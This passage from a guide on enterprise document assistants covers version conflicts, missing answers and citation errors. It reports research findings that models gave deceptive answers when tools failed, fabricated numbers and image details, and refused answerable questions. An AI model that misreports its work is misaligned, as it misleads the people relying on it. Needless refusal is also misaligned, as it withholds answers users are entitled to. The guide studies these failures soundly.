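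It is difficult to tell afterwards which document an answer came from. *GT-FENG* (2026) compared nine models' wrong answers about Medicaid, a US health programme run by the states, with values from official records. At first, 575 wrong answers matched only another state's value, which suggested that the models had mixed up the states. When the comparison included more records, the number fell to 325. Different records can contain the same value, so a match does not prove that the model used that record. If a model gives a wrong cap of 5% and four old contracts contain that figure, you cannot tell from the figure alone which contract it came from.

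When a question concerns only one document, the simplest remedy is to remove the similar ones. The assistant can identify the supplier, contract number and year from the question and keep only documents that match all three. A question such as "How has the cap changed since 2021?" needs the older versions, so the assistant should keep them and extract from each document separately to avoid mixing them up.

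### Choosing between documents that disagree

Some documents only appear to disagree. One may give a price rise in euros per 100 units, while another gives the same rise as a percentage. In other cases, each document is correct for a different period.

| What differs | Example | How to settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Version | The contract has a cap of 5% and its amendment 3% | Use the amendment for the terms it changes |
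| Date | The cap is 5% in 2026 and 3% in 2027 | Use the value for the period in question |
| Unit | One document gives euros per 100 units, another a percentage | Convert both values, then compare them |
| Authority | The signed contract has a cap of 3%, but a salesperson's email promises 2% | Use the contract, unless the email legally changes it |

These checks can be combined into a single rule for choosing a value. The assistant converts the values to one unit, keeps those that apply to the period in question, and then prefers the one from the source with the most authority. If several sources have equal authority, it uses the latest one that changes the term. The company has to decide in advance which sources have authority over which facts, because a signed contract may settle a price but not the name of the current account manager.

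Many assistants use a simpler rule and prefer the newest version. For questions about US Treasury Bulletins, *Muted Distillation* (2026) instructs the agent to use the most recent revision unless the question names a date or document, and not to rely on the first matching value it finds. This works for successive editions of one publication, but in a company's files the newest document may repeat an old figure. If someone copies the 5% cap from an old spreadsheet into this week's minutes, the minutes are newer than the amendment but do not change the contract. The assistant should therefore compare the dates when terms take effect, not the dates of the files.

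Instructing a model to use the latest figure may not be enough either, as the OfficeQA Pro agents showed. If the model first extracts each value with its source and date, a program can select the latest one more reliably.

When the rule doesn't leave a single value, the assistant should give both, each with its source, and explain what would settle the matter. This may happen when two signed amendments have the same date but different caps, or when there is no record of whether the supplier signed an amendment. In the second case, the assistant could write: "Amendment 2 sets the cap at 3%, but I found no signed copy. Without the amendment, the cap is 5%. The legal department can confirm which applies." An average of 4% would be wrong whichever cap applies. When the rule does settle the matter, the answer can give 3% and briefly mention that it replaced 5%.

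### Records that change over time

A fact can change several times in chat, email and slides before anyone updates the official page. *MMEnterprise-Bench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) simulates this for 30 projects based on public papers and reports. Simulated team members share figures, find mistakes and correct them, while the earlier messages and files remain. The collection has 7,140 records, about a fifth of them images, slides or PDF pages. Of the 1,613 questions, 424 concern conflicts between sources or between points in time.

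With ten records, the best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, correctly answered 67.5% of simple extraction questions, but only 36.3% of questions about conflicts between sources and 32.5% of questions about earlier versions. With 50 records, these scores rose to 77.6%, 55.2% and 56.1%. Some of the difficulty comes from search, because the first ten records contained only 41.3% of the needed evidence across all questions. A model that receives only the old value cannot detect that it was corrected.

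Taking the newest value is not enough to answer some questions. In one case, a revised memo corrected a count of interviews from 43 to 34 and added a new row with a count of 23. A page in Notion, a shared workspace, still gave 32. The question asked for the value in the new row. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 34, which was current and came from the right memo but described something else.

In another case, a team moved a deadline from 20:00 on 1 September to 18:00 on 2 September. The model gave the current deadline correctly. When asked for the deadline just before the change, it gave the new one again, although the old one was in the records. An assistant can handle such questions by building a short timeline in which each row has a value, the time it took effect, the time it stopped applying and its source. The previous deadline is then in the row above the current one.

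### How much text to give the model

Lee and colleagues also measured how accuracy changed with the number of records in the prompt.

| Records in the prompt | Needed evidence included | GPT-5.6 Sol | Qwen3.5-27B | Qwen3.5-2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 41.3% | 52.6% | 38.6% | 23.6% |
| 50 | 57.0% | 68.0% | 50.3% | 25.0% |
| 100 | 64.8% | 75.9% | 56.2% | 22.2% |

The two larger models kept improving up to 100 records. The smallest got slightly worse from 50 to 100 records, although its prompt contained more of the evidence. A company that uses a small model to save money should therefore test whether a longer prompt helps.

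These figures combine the benefit of more evidence with the harm of more text, so they do not isolate how much a long prompt lowers accuracy. Seekr's test comes closer to isolating the harm, because the correct statement was in the prompt both times and only the surrounding documents changed. The models lost 5 to 10 points, which suggests that a few similar documents can noticeably reduce accuracy, even if 100 mostly unrelated records do not for a strong model. Extracting from one document at a time avoids both problems, since no prompt has to contain the whole set.

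### Inferring a relation that no document states

Employees often ask about relations that everyone in a team knows and nobody has written down. In *ENTLORE*, Zheng, Wu and Liu (2026) tested such questions on a real company's documents, which they translated from Chinese and anonymised. The benchmark, released in August 2026, has 2,341 documents and 907 questions. For 469 questions, one document states the answer, and for 204 the model has to combine facts from several. The other 234 are about a relation that no document states.

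One example involves an engineer, a module (a part of a software system) and a project. A report says that the engineer worked on the module. Other documents show that the module belongs to the project. No document says that the engineer worked on the project, but a colleague would say so without hesitation. Zheng and colleagues express the reasoning as a rule:

engineer worked on module + project contains module → engineer contributed to project

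They worked out the correct answers using private company records and rules like this, neither of which the models received.

Finding the right documents is not enough to answer questions about unstated relations. Eight models that received the documents they needed still failed on 30.4% of these questions, compared with 12.6% of questions with the answer in one document and 6.2% of those that combined stated facts.

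The 30.4% probably overstates how often the models could not make the inference. The models had instructions to use only what they had read and not to assert facts absent from the pages, yet these questions required an answer that no page contained. In 19.5% of the zero-scoring answers to these questions, the model explicitly said that the fact was missing. Eight of the questions asked how many people had worked on a project. The models named the right people but would not give the total, because no document stated it. Those questions account for about three of the 30.4 percentage points.

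An assistant therefore needs permission to make certain inferences, within limits. The company can write down the rules its employees already use and list the exceptions. In one rule, Zheng and colleagues excluded reviews, meetings and help given across teams, because attending a project's meeting doesn't mean someone worked on the project. The assistant then looks for a passage that supports each part of the rule, checks the exceptions and presents the result as an inference: "Amara worked on the billing module, which belongs to Project Lark, so she probably contributed to Project Lark. No document says this directly." It should cite both sources so the reader can check each step.

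### Entity graphs and compiled wikis

Ordinary search treats each chunk separately, so it cannot directly follow a path from engineer to module to project. Some systems build that path in advance. In GraphRAG, a language model reads the chunks and extracts entities, such as people, modules and projects, and the relations between them. Software combines the results into a graph, a network in which "Amara" is linked to "billing module", which is linked to "Project Lark". The software also groups closely connected entities, and the model writes a report on each group. To answer, the system can follow the links from the entities named in the question or use the group reports.

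A compiled wiki organises the documents as pages that an agent can browse. In the version that Zheng and colleagues tested, a language model gives each document a type, a description and tags, and summarises the directories, but leaves the text of the documents unchanged. Software links two pages when one contains the exact title of the other. An agent can start with a directory summary, open a page and follow its links, but it may miss a connection when a page uses a nickname instead of the full title.

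The table gives average scores for the eight models, which included GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

| Method | Answer in one document | Answer combines stated facts | Relation not stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword search | 62.4% | 51.4% | 34.0% |
| Vector search | 46.1% | 32.5% | 18.9% |
| Agent using vector search | 48.5% | 35.6% | 13.5% |
| Compiled wiki | 61.7% | 52.5% | 27.7% |
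| Entity graph (GraphRAG) | 63.2% | 45.3% | 36.2% |
| Needed documents supplied | 87.4% | 93.8% | 69.6% |

Plain keyword search performed nearly as well as the two prepared systems. On unstated relations it trailed the graph by only 2.2 points, and it beat the graph with three of the eight models. Zheng and colleagues suggest that project aliases, module names and ticket terms give it exact words to match. The agent did worse than a single vector search on these questions, although it could search repeatedly. A similar agent reached 69.6% when given the needed documents, so the first agent's main weakness was finding them with that index. A better index might change the result.

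The graph's advantage came largely from questions about certain relations. On 42 questions that linked something to a department, the graph scored 53% and keyword search scored 2%. On questions like the one about the engineer and the project, no method scored above 34%. When a single keyword or vector search could find all the needed documents, keyword search did better than the graph, scoring 54.9% to the graph's 48.5%.

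The average scores also don't show how the graph fails. On unstated relations, the graph's answers scored zero for 49% of the questions. Only 6% of those answers said that the requested fact was not in the documents, compared with 53% of the zero-scoring answers from keyword search. A wrong answer from the graph is therefore harder for an employee to recognise.

Small differences in the table are weak evidence, because the order of the methods changed when Zheng and colleagues repeated 176 questions on the original Chinese documents. Keyword search's score differed by 28 points between the two versions, and the graph's by 19. Supplying the needed documents scored highest in both.

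Building a graph also takes a lot of work, because a language model has to process the whole collection and then every document that changes. A relation it extracts wrongly can affect many later answers. A company should first check whether it already has the relations in a reliable system. If the staff directory lists everyone's department, the assistant can look it up there instead of inferring it from chat. A graph is more worthwhile when employees often ask about relations that are found only in scattered documents.

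### Conclusions that the sources do not support

An inference about the engineer and the project follows a rule that the company accepts. Unsupported synthesis follows no such rule, but it can read just as well. In one form, which Li and colleagues saw in SlackBench, a model treats a plan as finished work. Suppose meeting minutes include "We will renegotiate the cap by June", and a June email thanks the supplier for a productive call. A model may combine them into "We renegotiated the cap in June". That claim is in neither source, and the call may have ended without an agreement. Before an assistant reports that something happened, it should look for the result itself, such as a signed amendment.

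A similar problem arises when a question asks about something hard to measure and the model counts something easier instead. For example, an agent asked to find a project's top contributor might count messages. If messages are the only evidence, the agent should report who posted the most without naming a top contributor.

Models can also add causes. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that a summary may attach a plausible cause to a reported event while getting every name right. If one document records a price rise in March and another a fall in orders in April, the model may write that orders fell because of the price rise. The dates fit that explanation, but they would also fit a seasonal dip or a lost customer. The assistant should give a cause only if a source does, and should name that source, as in "The sales report attributes the fall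 to the price rise."

Li and colleagues do not report how often these errors occur, and the scores for their 14 summary tasks are a poor guide because the graders checked each summary for required points. Gemini 4 Argon covered 76.7% of those points and people using AI tools covered 82%, but a summary could cover most of the points and still contain an invented result. A company that tests summaries should also count the statements that the sources do not support.

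*Beyond fabrication* (2026) examined research writing rather than company documents. It compared numbers in papers written by AI agents with the agents' own experiment files. Of 53 unsupported claims, 47 used a number that existed in the files but belonged to another experiment, measure or run, and the other six used numbers that were missing from the files. In some cases the agents reported a standard deviation as an average, or one run's result as the average of several. The labels were sometimes a matter of judgment, since an annotator who labelled 20 claims a second time agreed with the original labels for only 75%. The study still suggests that checking only whether a number appears in the sources would miss most of these errors, so the check also has to confirm what the number measures.

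*Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (2026) tested whether models exaggerate what a paper establishes. Three recent models from OpenAI and Anthropic received research proposals that differed from published work in one or more parts, and rated how closely each paper they cited matched the proposal. Most claims of a close match were right when the proposal differed in only one part, but most were wrong when it differed in two parts or came from a distant field. A company's assistant could make the same error if an employee asks whether any contract covers price rises caused by energy costs, and it presents a general indexation clause as one that does.

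The models could recognise most of these exaggerations when they checked each paper separately. They rejected 120 of 138 wrong claims and kept 230 of 245 correct ones. Some of the improvement may have come from the full text of the papers, which they received for this check when it was available. An assistant can do something similar by checking whether each important sentence of its draft is fully supported, using only the sources behind that sentence. When a sentence depends on two documents, the check has to include both, because either one alone may not be enough.

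## Recognising that the documents do not contain the answer

Suppose an employee asks what price cap Contract 1215 sets for 2027, and the contract doesn't set one. Vector search still returns the ten closest chunks, because it ranks whatever is in the index, even if none of it answers the question. Some of those chunks will probably contain price caps from other contracts. The assistant should decline to give a figure, but what else it should tell the employee depends on why the answer is missing.

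### Five reasons for a missing answer

| Why the answer is missing | A good reply |
|---|---|
| Nobody recorded the fact | "I read Contract 1215 and both its amendments. None of them sets a cap for 2027." |
| The search did not find it | "I found no cap for 2027 in the contract archive. I have not searched email." |
| The employee may not open the document | "I found no cap in the documents you can open. The legal department can confirm the terms." |
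| The question has a false premise, such as "Why did we raise the cap in Contract 1182 to 6%?" | "I found no rise to 6%. Amendment 2 lowered the cap from 5% to 3%." |
| A file failed to load | "I could not read Amendment 1, so I don't know whether it changes the cap." |

From its prompt alone, the assistant can't tell whether nobody recorded a fact, the search missed it, or the permission filter removed it. "I found nothing" is accurate in all three cases because it describes the search, but "There is nothing" is a claim about the company's records and is true only if nobody recorded the fact.

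Even in carefully labelled data, questions marked as unanswerable often have an answer outside the text the annotators saw. *TyDi QA* is a public set of questions about Wikipedia, some of which its annotators marked as unanswerable. *Better Retrievers, Worse Labels* (2026) cites an earlier finding that failed retrieval accounted for 50% to 74% of those.

An assistant can justify saying that the documents do not contain the answer if it has read every document where the answer could be. This is practical for one contract when a register lists all its amendments, but not for a collection of 40,000 documents. Even for the single contract, the reply should name the documents the assistant read, so that the employee can notice a missing amendment.

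When an assistant searches only the documents a user is allowed to open, it should use the same wording for every unsuccessful search. If it adds "in the documents you can open" only when the permission filter has removed something, the phrase reveals that a hidden document exists.

For many questions, the documents contain only part of the answer. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026) studies these questions, where the assistant should answer some parts and decline others. If an employee asks for the caps in twelve contracts and one contract has none, the assistant should give the eleven caps and say that the twelfth contract has none. Refusing the whole question would withhold the eleven caps, and leaving out the twelfth contract would make the list look complete.

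### Two benchmarks with very different results

EnterpriseRAG-Bench includes 20 questions that its documents do not answer. Sun and colleagues report that keyword search, vector search and the agent with shell tools all scored 100% on them. In SlackBench, Li and colleagues set 48 tasks that an agent should decline or correct, and scores ranged from 1.4% to 90.3%.

The perfect scores must be due mainly to the tasks, the grading and the way the model received its evidence, rather than to better models. GPT-5.4 wrote all the answers in EnterpriseRAG-Bench, but it scored only 21.5% on SlackBench's unanswerable tasks.

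A language model wrote each unanswerable question in EnterpriseRAG-Bench after reading a group of related documents. The question fell just outside what they covered, so a search would return plausible but useless results. Many tests instead pair a passage with an unrelated question, which makes it obvious that the answer is missing. *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence* (Chen, Hua and Xiao, 2026) showed this on the public dataset SQuAD 2.0. Counting the words that a question shared with the passage distinguished answerable questions from unrelated ones almost perfectly, but it did little better than chance when people had written the unanswerable question about that passage.

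However, the grading was lenient. An assistant passed a question by acknowledging that the information was not available, so one that declined every question would also have scored 100%. There were also only 20 questions, so a system that failed on one such question in ten would still have a 12% chance of getting them all right.

SlackBench includes three kinds of unanswerable task. In the first, nobody recorded the answer, for instance because the team never ran the relevant test. In the second, the question contains a false premise. In the third, the question sets a time limit, such as "before 10 January", but the only answer in the chat comes from a later date. The agent has to give the correct reason for declining, so a general "I could not find this" can fail. This requirement is stricter than EnterpriseRAG-Bench's and closer to what an employee needs, because someone who believes a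 false premise will go on believing it if the assistant only reports an unsuccessful search.

| Agent | Search tasks | Unanswerable tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon in Antigravity | 70.7% | 90.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 in Claude Code | 71.8% | 75.0% |
| Muse Wonder in Muse Code | 81.0% | 62.5% |
| GPT 6 Astra in Codex CLI | 62.1% | 54.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 in Claude Code | 38.5% | 26.4% |
| GPT-5.5 in OpenHands | 60.9% | 25.7% |
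| Gemini 3 Flash Preview in Gemini CLI | 42.5% | 1.4% |
| People using AI tools | 91% | 90% |

A model's skill at finding information is a poor predictor of its skill at recognising when the information is missing. GPT-5.5 did far better than Claude Haiku 4.5 on search tasks but slightly worse on unanswerable ones. Giving an agent better access to the data didn't close the gap between the two skills either. Reading the exported chat files directly raised GPT-5.5's search score in Codex CLI by 17 points but brought its score on unanswerable tasks to only 27.8%.

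More reasoning helped some models but not others. Claude Opus 4.7 improved from 50.0% at its lowest reasoning setting to 72.9% at its highest, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 41.7% to 33.3%. A company therefore has to test how well a model recognises missing answers, using the model and settings it plans to use.

### Correcting a false premise at the start

In one SlackBench task, the agent is told that a researcher called Jordan recommended reducing an experiment from three conditions to two, and has to say which condition the team dropped. In fact Nancy made the recommendation and Jordan agreed afterwards. The agent found both messages and noted the contradiction in its reasoning, but decided that Jordan's agreement was close enough and answered that Jordan had recommended dropping the collaborative condition.

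The grader required the answer to name Nancy, but would have accepted either the name of the condition or a refusal. That standard is reasonable when an employee asks who approved a supplier's price rise, because the employee may repeat a wrong name to an auditor. It may seem strict to someone who only wants to know about the experiment.

Li and colleagues found that GPT models tended to answer first and correct the premise only at the end, as in the OpenRouter example, where the reply opened with "Yes". This happened on 25% of the unanswerable tasks for GPT 6 Astra and 21% for GPT 6.1 Sol, compared with 8% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 6% for Muse Wonder in Claude Code. A careful reader would eventually reach the correction, but someone who copies the first sentence into an email would miss it.

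The assistant can reduce this risk by listing what the question assumes before it answers. "Why did we raise the cap in Contract 1182 to 6%?" assumes that the cap was raised and that the new cap was 6%. The assistant should look for evidence of both and put any correction in its first sentence. Li and colleagues did not test different instructions, so it is unclear how much an instruction to do this would help. Noticing a false assumption is not always enough, since the agent in the Jordan example noticed the contradiction and answered anyway.

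### Judging whether the evidence is sufficient

Another approach is to check the retrieved text before the model answers. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines a context as sufficient if it supports a plausible answer to the question. The check needs only the question and the text, so an assistant can run it without knowing the right answer. A clause that gives the cap "as set out in Schedule C" is insufficient alone but sufficient when the prompt also contains Schedule C.

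A language model can judge fairly well whether retrieved text is sufficient to answer a question. Gemini 1.5 Pro, given instructions and one example, agreed with human labels on 93% of 115 difficult cases. Joren and colleagues then used the labels to show that models were less likely to decline a question when they were given retrieved text. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined 84.1% of questions without retrieved text and 52% with it, while Gemini 1.5 Pro's rate fell from 100% to 18.6%. Part of that drop is desirable, because the retrieved text often contained the answer. But when the text was insufficient, the models still gave many wrong answers instead of declining. These models date from 2024, so the pattern is more useful now than the exact percentages.

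Text can be sufficient to answer a question and still be wrong. The original Contract 1182 is sufficient for the answer "5%", but an amendment has replaced that figure. The check can detect that the prompt is missing a cap, but not that it is missing an amendment. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) tested a similar problem by replacing the right answer in a passage with a plausible wrong one. Telling small models to abstain worked well when the evidence was missing, but not when it was misleading. For contracts, the system has to use version records and links between amendments to catch this error.

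Chen and colleagues had less encouraging results with instructions. They told 12 small open models to reply "unanswerable" when the documents lacked the answer. The models still answered 40.0% to 99.3% of the questions with insufficient evidence, and some refused many questions that they could have answered. Qwen3-14B, one of the more cautious models, answered 40.7% of the questions with insufficient evidence and refused 27.0% of those with sufficient evidence. The largest model had 32 billion parameters. Leading models would probably do better, but companies do use models of this size to save money.

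Their alternative, RINSE, scores the evidence before the main model sees it. It combines three checks:

- whether the passages cover every part of the question
- whether any passage contains text that looks like an answer
- whether a small language model, reading the passages together, treats them as sufficient

One test of RINSE compared sufficient and insufficient evidence from the same source example. RINSE gave the sufficient evidence the higher score 83.7% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. GPT-6 Luna, asked directly whether the evidence was sufficient, reached 78.4%. Luna's yes-or-no replies often produced ties, which counted as half correct, so the comparison favours a method that gives finer scores. RINSE's practical advantage is speed, as it typically takes 36.5 milliseconds on one graphics processor.

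### Searching again before declining

When a search returns too little to answer the question, the assistant may need to search again. If a search for "price cap" finds nothing for Contract 1215, the assistant can try "indexation" and "adjustment of charges", remove the date filter, or look up the contract number and read every document that contains it. It should decline to answer only after these searches fail, and then list the sources it searched.

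Without this step, an assistant may conclude that a fact is missing because a search for particular words found nothing, like the SlackBench agent that searched for the phrase "reluctant to take on work". Li and colleagues point out that relying on word matches also causes the opposite error, when an agent accepts a loosely matching message as proof. A keyword search can show that no indexed document contains a phrase, but an event may have happened without anyone using those words.

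When a question rests on a false assumption, further searching can make the error worse. Li and colleagues found that agents often kept searching under the wrong assumption and eventually made up an answer. The second search should therefore leave the assumption out. For example, searching for "Contract 1182 price cap" can return the amendment that lowered the cap, whereas "Contract 1182 increase to 6%" directs the search towards an increase that never happened.

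### Choosing a confidence threshold

An assistant can also decline whenever its confidence is below a threshold. Suppose a right answer is worth 1 point, declining is worth 0 and a wrong answer costs w points. If p is the probability that the answer is right, answering is worthwhile when:

p > w / (1 + w)

Suppose a correct answer earns one point and declining to answer earns none. If a wrong answer loses four points, the assistant should answer only when the probability that it is correct is above 80%. If a wrong answer loses one point, the threshold drops to 50%. The threshold should therefore be higher for a question about contract terms than for one about the canteen menu, because a wrong answer would do more harm.

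Estimating p is difficult. Joren and colleagues used two methods. For open models, they generated 20 answers to each question and had the model judge repeatedly whether they were correct. For commercial models, they asked the model for its two most likely answers and a probability for each. They combined the resulting confidence estimates with the sufficiency label to predict which answers would be wrong. Among the answers the models gave, this raised the share that were correct by 2% to 10% for Gemini, GPT and Gemma models, though it added nothing for Gemma on one difficult dataset.

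A model's confidence may be less reliable for company documents than for public facts. Chen and colleagues tested four methods that examine a generated answer on NeoQA, a dataset of invented news events that no model could have learned in training. All four scored about chance, between 50.3% and 52.0%, while RINSE reached 77.3%. The study used a small model, and a larger one might judge its own answers better. Still, supplier contracts are like invented news in that the model has no prior knowledge to check them against.

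Any threshold that prevents some wrong answers also causes some needless refusals. Chen and colleagues measured this trade-off by putting RINSE in front of their 12 models. The share of questions the models answered fell from 63.6% to 51.1% for questions that had insufficient evidence, but it also fell from 86.1% to 78.3% for questions that had sufficient evidence. The table applies these rates to 1,000 questions at two imaginary companies.

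| Questions with insufficient evidence | Check used | Answers without sufficient evidence | Needless refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 of 1,000 | No | 64 | 125 |
| 100 of 1,000 | Yes | 51 | 195 |
| 500 of 1,000 | No | 318 | 70 |
| 500 of 1,000 | Yes | 256 | 109 |

When 100 questions lack evidence, the check prevents 13 unsupported answers and adds 70 needless refusals. It is worth using only if an unsupported answer is at least five to six times as harmful as a needless refusal. When 500 questions lack evidence, it prevents 62 unsupported answers and adds 39 needless refusals, so it is worth using even if both mistakes are equally harmful. This calculation ignores that an unsupported answer can be right by luck and that a refusal can prevent a wrong answer. A company can make its own version of the table once it knows how often its documents lack the answer.

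### Training models to decline

Developers can also train a model to say when it cannot answer. Joren and colleagues tried the simplest version, in which the correct reply in some training examples was "I don't know". The trained models gave more correct answers in many cases, but they still invented answers more often than they declined. Mistral 3 declined more often after training but gave fewer correct answers.

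OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes training the model on tasks that were partly or wholly impossible, some with disabled tools or missing content, and rewarding it for admitting that it could not finish. When its browsing tool was broken, GPT-5's thinking version gave deceptive answers 11% of the time, compared with 61% for its predecessor, o3. On AbstentionBench, a broader set of questions that includes many unanswerable ones, it recognised 53% of the cases in which it should decline to answer, compared with 44% for o3. The measures differ, but the improvement was much larger in a situation that OpenAI had included in training, so the behaviour may not transfer well to other kinds of missing information.

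Chen and colleagues object that a model rewarded for its final answer may learn which facts it knows without learning to judge the evidence. It earns the reward for a fact it remembers from training even when the retrieved text doesn't support it. The training also has to be repeated for each new model, and later training can weaken its effect. A company that buys its model from someone else can more easily control a separate check on the evidence.

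### Answers about files that the model never read

When an upload fails or a scan is empty, the model may receive a question about a file without any of the file's contents. OpenAI tested this by removing every image from CharXiv, a benchmark of questions about charts. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5* (2025), o3 gave confident answers about the missing images 86.7% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-5.

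The improvement did not carry over fully to the next models. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (December 2025) reported that GPT-5.2 Thinking was at first more likely than earlier models to invent answers about missing images. OpenAI traced part of the problem to prompts with strict formats, such as "Only output an integer", which prevented the model from reporting that the image was missing. An assistant that extracts price caps into a table therefore needs to be able to enter "file not read" as well as "not stated".

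Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, asked models from several developers questions about images in 20 categories without supplying the images. The models, which included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time on average. With extra instructions of the kind common in benchmark tests, most models did so 90% to 100% of the time. They invented details such as number plates and expiry dates, and their descriptions looked the same as those of real images. GPT-5's 9% rate on missing charts may therefore not hold for a scanned contract or a photograph of a delivery note.

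*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) offers an explanation for why models answer questions about missing images. Training data almost never contain such questions, and a model can often guess the answer from the question alone. For 46.1% of the paper's test questions, at least one of five commercial models answered correctly without the image. Training on more examples of the same kind would not teach a model to notice that an image is missing.

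Ordinary software can reliably detect when a file could not be read. The program that loads the file can check whether the download succeeded, how many pages the file has and how many characters the parser extracted. If a forty-page contract yields no text, the program can stop the model from answering about it and add a notice to the reply, such as "Amendment 1 could not be opened." It should do the same when only one of several files fails, because the model can write a fluent answer from the others and the employee would have no reason to suspect that anything was missing.

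## Citing sources correctly

When an assistant answers, it should cite its sources so that the employee can check them. Someone who sees "3% (Contract 1182, Amendment 2)" will usually assume that the amendment sets a 3% cap and that the assistant took the figure from there, but either assumption can be wrong.

### Three ways to make a citation

Many assistants number the chunks in the prompt and instruct the model to write a marker such as [2] after each statement. Software then turns the marker into a link. If the software accepts only numbers that belong to chunks in the prompt, every link leads to a real document, but the model can still write the wrong number.

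Other assistants add citations after the model has written its answer. Software looks for a passage that matches each sentence. It may compare embeddings or use an entailment check, in which a model judges whether a passage supports a statement. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, point out that such a citation can't show how the model reached its answer, because the software chose it later. *C²-Cite* (2026) describes a variant that uses the model's internal signals, such as its attention patterns, to trace statements to their sources. This takes extra computation and needs access to the model's internals, which companies that rent a model rarely have.

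In the third method, the model first copies the relevant passages word for word. Software confirms that they are in the documents, and the model then writes its answer from them.

| Method | What software can guarantee | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Written with the answer | The cited document was in the prompt | It may not support the statement |
| Added afterwards | The cited passage exists and resembles the statement | The model may have used something else |
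| Tied to checked quotations | The quoted words are in the cited document | They may not support the statement, or may be the wrong words to quote |

*Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation* (Saxena, Padia and colleagues, 2025) compared writing citations with the answer and adding them afterwards, mostly using Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model. On one set of questions, the most advanced system that added citations afterwards cited 75% of the expected sources, compared with 37% for the one that wrote them with the answer. On a fact-checking set, the system that cited while writing scored higher for correctness (94% against 75%) but cited only 27% of the expected sources, against 74%. The systems also differed in other ways, so the study doesn't isolate the effect of timing. Giving the model retrieved passages mattered more, raising correctness on the fact-checking set from 27% to 77% for citations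 written with the answer.

### Checking quotations before answering

*EvidenT* (Kabra, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested the quotation method at the financial data company Bloomberg. The researchers first ran an ordinary assistant for a month with 55 employees, who asked roughly 4,000 questions. Some of its links led to pages that did not exist, some cited documents did not contain the claimed text, and the right passage was often hard to find in long documents.

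Their replacement measures what share of a quotation's five-word sequences also occur in the cited document. The software keeps the quotation if more than 70% do, and cuts it down to the matching part if fewer do. If none do, it looks for the text in the other retrieved documents and corrects the link, or drops the quotation. The team compared this with two simpler methods on about 500 questions from the pilot, using Llama models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters.

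| Method | Answers citing a source that experts had marked (8B / 70B) | Answers with a link the search had not returned (8B / 70B) |
|---|---|---|
| Citations written with the answer | 52% / 73% | 31% / 18% |
| Citation required after every sentence | 47% / 71% | 54% / 23% |
| Checked quotations | 77% / 93% | 0% / 0% |

Requiring a citation after every sentence increased the number of answers with invented links, probably because the model had to supply a link even when it had no suitable source.

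The 70% threshold is too loose for contracts. The clause "the Supplier may raise prices by no more than 3%" has ten words, which form six overlapping five-word sequences. If the model miscopies 3% as 5%, only the last sequence changes, so the quotation scores 83% and passes. A company should require an exact match, at least for numbers, dates, names and words such as "not".

*Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation* (2026) describes a way to prevent copying errors. While the model writes a quotation, software lets it choose only words that come next in the cited document.

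A model can copy text exactly and still copy the wrong text. *ACL-Verbatim* (2026) tested models that extract passages from research papers. A small model trained for the task found 45% of the words that people had marked as relevant (its recall), and 65% of the words it extracted were relevant (its precision). Mistral Small, a general-purpose model, had a recall of 56% but a precision of only 40%.

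*Attributable by Construction* (2026) describes a system that links every sentence of a summary to a specific passage in the source, and lists what can still go wrong. The model may misread the passage, or fill in the wrong name or date when it rewrites a sentence to stand alone. The link may point to the wrong place because the same words occur there, such as "no more than 3%" in a clause about late fees. The system may merge two claims that differ slightly, and the final check for support can be wrong.

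### Six kinds of citation error

| Error | Example |
|---|---|
| The source does not exist | The answer links to an Amendment 4 that nobody wrote |
| A real source does not support the claim | The answer cites a clause on delivery times for the price cap |
| The version or author is wrong | It cites an unsigned draft, or names the person who forwarded an email as its author |
| A secondary source appears as the original | It cites meeting minutes that repeat the cap, as if they had set it |
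| One citation covers several claims | "The cap is 3% and excludes energy costs [1]", although source 1 gives only the cap |
| The model did not use the supporting source | It cites the amendment but took the 3% from a spreadsheet |

Readers are less likely to notice that a real source does not support a claim when the claim is correct. In *VisProve* (2026), a test of questions about scientific documents, one model read the correct answer from a chart but cited the text next to it. Newer and larger models also make this kind of error. *DS@GT ARC at LongEval* (2026) scored how well cited documents supported answers to scientific questions. GPT-5.5 gave the most relevant answers but scored 0.417 out of 1, while a system with a step that corrected citations scored 0.758. The paper concludes that GPT-5.5 answered mainly from what it had learned in training. It also reports that the correction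 step made no statistically significant difference, so the other system's lead must come mostly from something else.

Version errors can even get into the reference answers that researchers use for grading. *VersionRAG* (2025) reports that people checked 120 of its reference answers and found two that relied on the wrong order of versions. One placed a release candidate, a trial version of software, after the finished release.

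An accurate secondary source can still be the wrong one to cite. *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing* (2026) gives the example of police officers whose names appear in an internal affairs report, a court report and an incident summary. Any of the three is enough to confirm a name. But if two of them copied the name from the third, citing all three makes the evidence look stronger than it is. The same happens when an assistant cites an amendment along with two sets of minutes that repeat it.

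When one citation covers several claims, the reader can't tell which of them the source supports. *PaperTrail* (2026) links such broad citations to mistaken synthesis across sources. A citation can also be attached to the wrong part of a sentence. In an example from Wallat and colleagues, someone asks how long a character in the novel *The Choice* was in a coma. The answer cites sources for the title and the word "novel", but not for "three months", the only part the reader needed to check.

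### Invented references in commercial systems

Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, measured how often commercial systems cite web pages that don't exist. They examined links from ten systems' answers to 100 research questions. If a link failed, they looked for the page in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of the web. They counted the link as dead if the archive had a copy of the page, and as invented if it didn't.

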